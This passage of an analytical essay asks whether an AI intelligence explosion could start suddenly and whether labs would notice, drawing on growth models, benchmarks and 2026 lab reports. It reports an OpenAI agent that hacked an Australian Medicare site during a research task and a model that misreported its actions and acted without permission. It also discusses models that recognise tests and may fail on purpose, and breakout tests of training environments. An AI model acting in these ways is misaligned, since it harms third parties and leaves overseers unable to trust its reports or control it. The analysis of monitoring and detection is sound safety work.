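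Suppose a company's research labour jumped from 2,000 researchers to 20 million. On the pessimistic assumption that λ is 0.5 and β is 1, r is only 0.5, so progress must slow down after the jump. But the ten-thousandfold increase in labour would still make progress a hundred times as fast on the first day. If A had been doubling every 4.5 months, the first year's worth of progress at the old pace would take about six days. The first five years' worth would take about 13 months, by which time progress would have slowed to its pace before the jump.

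So a fizzle could look much like an explosion for the first year. Vinge's scenario may be alarming even without a true runaway, if the overhang is large and the researchers can use it.

Even a very large number of AI researchers might not be able to set off a runaway. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, criticizes the standard model of R&D for letting progress go arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to make changes, test them and learn from the results. Some steps in AI experiments must also wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to divide up the work and learn from one another.

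Trammell extends the model to include the technology for coordinating parallel work. If that technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual prediction holds. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

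AIs doing research would have some advantages over human researchers, since they could share code and start work with the same information. But copies of one model also share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Whether chips would hold it back

Even if a large group of AI researchers coordinated perfectly, they might spend most of their time waiting for chips. How much this matters depends on how well better thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing their experiments better. If σ is close to zero, research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, so adding only one of them doesn't help.

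A standard formula for combining the two is

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

R is research output, L is thinking labour and K is computing power for experiments. Set both inputs to 1 at the start, then increase only the labour:

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

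If σ is 0.5, even an infinite workforce could at most double output, but if σ is 2, the sudden increase in researchers would have as large an effect as the simple growth model implies.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research with two versions of a model and got opposite results. In the basic version, computing power and labour were strong substitutes, which made a software-only explosion plausible. The other version accounted for the growing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models, and gave a σ of about zero. The researchers warn that their data were limited, particularly on wages and research computing.

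Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If an idea needs testing at nearly full size, a laboratory whose chips stay the same can test only a few ideas at a time. More efficient algorithms don't obviously solve this. They reduce the computing each experiment needs, but as Chan and colleagues note, they also make the full-size training run more powerful, so the experiments have to keep up with it.

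*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew a comment exchange that shows why history hasn't resolved this. One participant argued that research computing had grown more than ten-million-fold since the image-recognition network AlexNet, so researchers had already coped with an enormous range of chip-to-person ratios. Another replied that the scarce resource was the number of experiments near the size of the largest current model, which had not grown in that way. The reply seems right about the limits of the historical evidence. Chips and model sizes grew together, so we can't infer from the past what happens when the amount of thinking grows without more computing power.

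Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a further way in which chips could matter. Some of the best algorithms may work well only in large models. In an extreme version,

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 until the laboratory gets more chips. A brilliant AI researcher in that world would soon have a drawer full of designs that it couldn't use.

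There is some evidence that past progress was biased towards large models in this way, though much less extremely. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because computing power was growing, which made them worth looking for. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers could look for different ones. The chip bottleneck may be both the strongest and the least settled reason to doubt a software-only explosion.

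### Why the length of a cycle matters

As in the nuclear pile, k alone doesn't set the pace. At k = 1.01, progress per cycle doubles after about 70 cycles, and at k = 1.2 it doubles after about four. The same growth can therefore take years or hours:

| Length of one cycle | Doubling at k = 1.01 | Doubling at k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 17 years | 11 months |
| One week | 16 months | 27 days |
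| One day | 10 weeks | 4 days |
| One hour | 3 days | 4 hours |

If a laboratory's k crept past 1 and each cycle took three months, progress would speed up slowly. After a year at k = 1.01, progress per cycle would be only 4 per cent higher than at the start, a change as hard to tell from noise as Fermi's counts were near the threshold. The laboratory could miss the crossing and still have years to notice the acceleration that followed.

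A jump in ability is more dangerous because it might take k from well below 1 to well above it in a single step. But even at k = 2, three-month cycles would allow only four doublings in the first year. A runaway within Vinge's few hundred hours would require very short cycles as well as a high k.

Ord shows that the usual growth model obscures this requirement, because its equation lets each improvement feed back instantly. With the equation dA/dt = A² and time measured in three-month units, A starts at 1 and reaches infinity after three months. But if the improvements take effect only at the end of each three-month cycle, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million over 15 months. That is still extremely fast growth, but A stays finite, and it has only doubled by the time the continuous version reaches infinity.

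More generally, Ord proves that growth with discrete cycles can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles shrink towards zero quickly enough. He thinks it highly unlikely that they could shrink indefinitely. In practice, this means a very fast takeoff has to slow down once the cycle reaches its shortest possible length.

Eth and Davidson recognised that training a model from scratch takes months and that experiments are expensive, but found possible workarounds. In a post about the paper, they argued that better algorithms have already made training and experiments more efficient, so AI could keep shortening both. A laboratory could also repeatedly improve the same model with further training instead of training a new one from scratch.

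Both workarounds are plausible, though shortening a three-month run to an hour on the same chips would require a roughly 2,200-fold gain in efficiency. At one common estimate of the recent pace, a threefold gain each year, that would take seven years. An intelligence explosion would shorten that time, but its training cycles would first have to shrink from months to weeks to days. It is therefore hard to see how a takeoff that depended on retraining could start with hour-long cycles, though it could reach them later.

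The improvement loops that are already short don't change the model's weights. An AI system could rewrite its own harness, test the new version and start again within an hour. This version of the scenario is the closest to what Vinge described. But a harness can use only the abilities the weights provide, so the gains may soon run out. The memory that ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra raised its score to almost 100 per cent, which left little room for another such gain on the same games.

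### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out whether the loop is already above the threshold. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The first is the same as r in the growth model. The other two account for AI doing only part of the research today.

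They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They measure capability with Epoch's index, and find that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. How much each point helps research is unknown. To pass the threshold, one more point, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

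Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive in 2026. In early 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower, there was no conclusive evidence of any benefit. If the whole fourfold gain came over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, compounded. At that rate, tripling efficiency would make research about 1.9 times as productive, which is less than the threefold increase in research effort needed to keep up the pace.

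That corresponds to a k of roughly 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this feedback is still too weak to keep AI progress accelerating by itself, although it seems to be growing stronger. The 22-author paper cites this work and also puts productivity gains below the threshold, but says newer systems are probably approaching it.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. One recent estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, below the present 9 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would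 raise the threshold.

An average over 16 points can also understate the benefit of the latest one. If the benefit of each point rose steadily from zero and the total was fourfold, the last point would add about 17 per cent, slightly more than the threshold. If the total was twofold, it would add about 9 per cent. So the claim that feedback is getting stronger has better support than the claim that it is still too weak.

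Cunningham and colleagues also warn that crossing the threshold might produce only a "growth spurt". Code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI may also become very good at research with quick, checkable results before it becomes good at anything broader. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick low-hanging fruit. A better robot can suddenly pick many more apples, but some remain out of its reach.

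### What the laboratories report

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that AI completes it with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic also reports that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of its approved code by May.

OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. A chart from OpenAI's report, which Willison reproduced, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guessed that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access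 to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

These figures are all self-reported, and none measures how much faster AI is improving. A company can spend more on agents without getting proportionally more from them, and if agents make code easier to produce, engineers will write more of it. Even if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly, the speed-up would be only 1.35 times, by the earlier arithmetic. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), objected that results on OpenAI's real research tasks looked flat.

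Evidence from outside the companies is also less dramatic. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over the contest, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. That averages about 4 per cent per improvement, which fits Hanson's picture of many small insights. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took people about 16 hours of work, though it called the figure very uncertain. It then let six AI models work on the already optimised program with budgets of up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far.

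Epoch's index doesn't show a speedup from AI-led research either. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the top score rose by about 15 points a year, close to the earlier pace of 14. But most of the rise in AI-led work at Anthropic came after the research behind the models that set those scores, so its effects may not have appeared yet.

Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion soon. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median superforecaster put the chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029 at 8 per cent, and the median expert put it at 20 per cent. These forecasts were made more than a year apart, and they can't replace measurements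 of the feedback loop.

### How to measure the loop

A laboratory could run a randomised trial to measure the most important unknown, which is how much a better model raises research productivity. It would give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, keep their chips and staff the same, and compare how much each team improved a model over several months. Counting code or asking people how productive they feel would not be enough. If a one-point gain on Epoch's index reliably made research more than 15 per cent more productive, the loop would be above the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate.

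Laboratories would also need to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, because the threshold depends on both. To find out how much the supply of chips limits research, they could give some teams twice the AI labour and others twice the computing power. Trammell proposes giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time, to see when adding agents stops helping.

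The most direct test would be to run the whole loop on a fixed set of chips with no human help. An AI system would improve the training of a small successor, the successor would do the same for the next, and researchers would record the gain from each round and how long it took. If each gain were smaller than the last, the loop would be dying out. If the gains grew for five or six rounds, and did so again in a larger model, that would be good evidence that one jump could set off a runaway. The length of the rounds would show how fast the runaway could go.

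## Whether the researchers would notice in time

How much warning people need depends on how quickly the improvement loop runs. Suppose a laboratory takes eight weeks to recognise runaway improvement. If each round takes three months, the laboratory will notice during the first round. But if each round takes a day and brings 20 per cent more progress than the one before, progress per round will have grown about 27,000-fold by the time the laboratory notices.

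A laboratory has three chances to get a warning. It can predict a model's abilities before training finishes, test the model during training, and watch what the model does once people are using it. The researchers in Vinge's imagined scenario got no warning at any of these stages.

### Predicting what a training run will produce

OpenAI showed in 2023 that it could forecast one property of a large model very accurately. While building GPT-4, it trained much smaller models in the same way and recorded the loss of each, which is its average error in predicting the next token. It then fitted the curve

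L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used for training, and c is the error that would remain however much computing power OpenAI used. The small models supply the values of a, b and c. Because b is negative, the loss falls towards c as C grows.

Suppose three small models, each trained with ten times as much computing power as the one before, end up 1, 0.8 and 0.64 above that floor. Each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so a model trained with 10,000 times the computing power of the third should end up about 0.26 above the floor. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's result across a similar gap shortly after the training run began, and the forecast was highly accurate.

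OpenAI also forecast a practical skill, GPT-4's ability to solve the short programming problems in a test called HumanEval. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were very accurate for one group and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

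The method extends the trend in the smaller models' success rates, so those models have to succeed at least occasionally. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model could solve at least once, given enough attempts. Vinge's catatonic models always fail, which leaves no trend to extend, so the method would not work in the case he had in mind.

Even when small models have some ability, forecasting a test score is harder than forecasting loss. For multiple-choice tests, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the wrong answers, whose probabilities also affect the score. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20 per cent and each of three wrong options 15 per cent, with the rest going to other text. It answers correctly because the right option is the most probable of the four. A larger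 model gives the right option 30 per cent but one wrong option 35 per cent, so it answers incorrectly and its score falls, even though its loss on the right answer has improved, perhaps exactly as forecast.

### Knowing the loss without knowing the abilities

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal loss figures and proposed that all developers track the same measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls it log-perplexity, another name for this kind of loss. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40 per cent.

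Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises which abilities OpenAI saw at each level. The middle column here converts its figures into probabilities:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 holds a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 makes good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
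| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the last range, but he wrote that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". Yudkowsky replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post that quotes this reply, adds that the measure covers only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little by this measure, so anyone watching it alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

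The figures are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 0.9 on the same word. If one company treats the word as one token and the other splits it in two, the first will report a loss of 0.9 per token and the second 0.45.

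One of Pachocki's examples comes quite close to Vinge's scene. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year. After an ordinary upgrade to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive in a single Slack thread, seemingly in a rush. But OpenAI's staff saw the results immediately because they had kept asking the same questions, and the earlier models were far from inert.

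Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research "as soon as 2027", with many basic advances in how developers train models coming in quick succession. So the researchers closest to the experiment might know that a surprise is likely and roughly when it will come, but have little idea what the next model will be able to do. This would be a less complete surprise than the one Vinge described in 1993, but the laboratory would still be unsure which tests to run.

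### The record of human forecasters

Outside forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median forecast among experts, who included AI scientists and industry leaders, was a score of 14 per cent in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. Models reached 33 per cent. Forecasters on the site Metaculus, however, expected "weakly general AI" too soon and have since moved their expected date later.

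Another group forecast benchmark scores more accurately. Its typical forecast for 2025 was about right on those scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI found that nearly three quarters of these forecasters claimed some experience in AI, and that half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Their success with benchmarks suggests that a year of progress is often predictable, at least to people who expect it to be fast. It doesn't confirm their forecasts of when machines will surpass people, because a forecaster can extend a trend correctly for one year and still misjudge its eventual result.

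None of these errors is like failing to foresee a runaway. A forecaster who expected 14 per cent and saw 33 per cent predicted the direction correctly but underestimated the pace. These forecasts also concern the best result from a whole industry, which averages over many experiments, whereas Vinge wrote about people surprised by one of their own experiments.

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent thought an argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. In that argument, AI systems do nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. The question didn't cover whether the change would start abruptly or take a laboratory by surprise, so the answers are better evidence that progress could speed up this much than that the change would start suddenly.

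Researchers are much less sure about timing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI Impacts' next survey, of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. They gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. The two questions are similar enough that a gap of 69 years suggests the answers depend heavily on the wording. Many of these researchers would therefore be surprised by the date of an intelligence explosion, even though they had believed one was possible.

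### Testing a model while it trains

A developer who can't forecast an ability may still be able to catch it during training. The best-known general measure for this is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. Like AISI's measure of cyber ability, it rates a model by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks the model can do. METR's tasks come mostly from software and research. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

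To find it, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time an expert needs, h is the time horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With s = 1, two models with horizons of 16 and 64 hours would do this well:

| Time an expert needs | 16-hour horizon | 64-hour horizon |
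|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 67% | 89% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 50% |

The models are hard to tell apart on short tasks because both usually succeed, so METR needs long ones. METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them took experts 8 hours or more, and only five took 16 hours or more (METR, 2026). The stronger model in the table would solve four of five 16-hour tasks on average, but the weaker one would also solve at least four about 19 per cent of the time, by luck.

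Those two models are two doublings apart, or 14 months of progress at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper. The 8-hour tasks would help distinguish them, but the estimate would still be rough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The best models have reached that range, so METR can no longer reliably measure how much a new model improves on earlier ones. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to find experts willing to spend several days on each.

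The length of the tasks is uncertain too, since one expert may take twice as long as another. In a note on its assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50 per cent horizons by around 30 per cent, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. Even the largest correction equals about nine months of progress at the original pace. That has little effect on a trend measured over several years, but it matters a great deal when judging whether a model released last week departs from the trend.

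A horizon also applies only to the kind of work METR tests. In another note, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision is poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR's focus on software and research makes sense for detecting an intelligence explosion, because those skills would drive one.

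### Models that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In one OpenAI training experiment, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Pachocki expects it to rise further and the main methods for checking how models behave to get worse.

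Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 4 per cent, which is close enough to the true rate to be useful. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, they will measure 0.25 per cent. A model could hide an ability in the same way, by failing on purpose whenever it recognises a test.

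The 20.6 per cent rate is a reason for caution but not evidence of concealment, because a model can recognise a test without hiding anything. It does raise a possibility that Vinge didn't discuss, which is that a capable model could seem weak because it had learned how to behave when people were measuring it. The models he imagined seemed lifeless because they were. Progress in grokking networks can also be hidden, but not because the networks have learned to behave differently when tested.

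### What OpenAI learned late

Researchers' last chance to notice a problem is by monitoring models in use, and in the summer of 2026 that monitoring worked slowly. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then hacked into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public files. The Australian government said the agent had not reached individual medical data.

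OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach, finding it on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. That was even longer than it had taken to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 30 days after discovering the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

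OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. So the company already had the evidence in June, but nobody had looked at it. One agent's misbehaviour is easy to overlook among that many runs. A runaway in AI research should be harder to miss, because it would use many chips and change results that researchers check every day. But its first unusual experiment might be as easy to overlook as the breach was.

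OpenAI then tried to shorten the delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. This monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. If OpenAI meets those targets, it could respond within about an hour to the kinds of behaviour the system recognises.

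### What OpenAI caught early

OpenAI identified the main danger of GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. On 7 August it determined that the model might have reached Critical, a level of cyberattack ability that OpenAI had defined in advance. It extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work involving the model. OpenAI said that month that many Astra workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to safer systems. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

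OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its public release, though it hoped to build later models from the same base. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the internal tests, in which the model wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

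These decisions are good evidence that a laboratory can detect a problem and act on it even when that requires a considerable sacrifice, but weaker evidence that it would notice the start of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI was already worried about cyberattacks and knew what to test for, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its conduct rather than any unexpected capabilities.

Holding back a release also comes too late for Vinge's scenario, because a laboratory can use a model in its own research without selling it. Checks on internal use therefore matter more here than checks on release. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework that covers models it has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools and requires a safety review before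 a model moves from research to internal use.

### The missing fire alarm

Even people who notice the evidence may not act on it. Yudkowsky argued this in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), starting from an experiment in which researchers let smoke into a room. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time. Students with people who ignored the smoke responded much less often, which Yudkowsky attributed to fear of looking foolish.

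Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes Yudkowsky's point that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People still leave the building when an alarm sounds, because everyone learns at once that it is "socially okay to react", so they no longer fear reacting. Yudkowsky argued that no comparable signal would announce AGI, so people would go on waiting for one.

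He also argued that experts' sense of how far away a technology is makes a poor substitute, because important technologies have often seemed decades away five years before they arrived. One of his examples was Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later, Fermi forecast his own pile's critical point by extrapolating from neutron counts, so the example also shows how much a good measurement can improve an expert's forecast.

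When the discussion site MetaFilter linked to the essay, a commenter objected that AI has had the opposite problem, since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the commenter had been alive. The objection is fair against any claim that experts always expect technologies too late. But someone who has heard many false predictions is even less likely to react to a true one, and Yudkowsky was worried that people would fail to react.

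Developers have since created something like an alarm by deciding beforehand what would count as dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares AI companies' published plans for keeping risks acceptable. METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023 and later counted twelve. The companies name thresholds of ability, list the safeguards required at each one, and typically plan tests during training and before and after release. An engineer who finds that a model has crossed a threshold doesn't have to persuade colleagues that there is reason to worry, because the company has already agreed to respond.

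The threshold for cyberattacks worked this way with Astra, where preliminary evidence was enough to stop a good deal of work. Such thresholds are the best reply to Yudkowsky's argument so far, but companies can set them only for abilities they have thought of, and people still have to recognise a warning when it comes. OpenAI's staff failed to recognise the alert before the Hugging Face attack.

AI companies have identified automated AI research as an ability to watch for. Its threshold matters most for an intelligence explosion, but it is also one of the hardest to interpret. METR (2025) noted that people disagree considerably about what the measurements imply. If a model passes the threshold and half the staff think the test means little, the result won't serve as a warning.

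### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed moving the decision earlier. It said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

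Under a threshold policy, training continues unless a test finds something alarming. A safety case instead requires the developer to explain why continuing is safe, or else stop training. That would help with unfamiliar abilities, because passing the tests is weak evidence of safety if nobody knows what the tests should look for.

Safety cases are hard to make for AI because developers can't predict which abilities the training run will produce, whereas an engineer arguing that an aircraft is safe knows roughly what the aircraft will do. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of AI ability. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and the investigation of incidents.

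A developer can partly avoid the problem by limiting what an unexpectedly capable model could do. OpenAI now thinks that frontier training should happen without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. If they fail, a somewhat stronger model will probably fail too. But tests with today's models are a poorer guide to what a much more capable model could do, so the case for containment weakens as the jump in capability grows, and is weakest in Vinge's case.

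By 18 November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases. Four days later Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI systems. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed successive thresholds, the first depending on how well people can monitor the models. Basing a limit partly on loss would have a clear advantage, because developers could agree to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.7, for example, without having to guess what a model at that level can do. They would still need other limits for gains from later training and harnesses, which the loss doesn't measure.

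### Measuring how quickly people notice

A laboratory could test how well its warnings work by planting surprises. One team would secretly train a model to have an unfamiliar ability, such as a new technique for improving other models, and include it among the ordinary versions sent to testers. The testers would know only that something might be unusual. The laboratory would record how many of the planted abilities they found, how long they took, and how often they raised an alarm about an unaltered model.

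The laboratory could test its monitoring by having agents perform harmless but forbidden actions at random times and measuring how long staff take to respond. An outside body should choose the abilities and actions, because a company that designs its own tests may choose easy ones.

Planted abilities might be easier or harder to find than ones that training produces by accident, so laboratories would also need to publish their real cases. For each case, they would give the date when the first sign of an unexpected ability or behaviour appeared in the records and the date when somebody recognised it. For the Medicare breach, those dates are 18 June and 11 August. If, over several years, the typical delay fell to a few days while a full cycle of AI improvement still took months, researchers would have good reason to expect to notice a runaway in its first cycle. If the delays stayed near eight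 weeks while the cycles shrank to days, an explosion could be far advanced before the people who started it knew.
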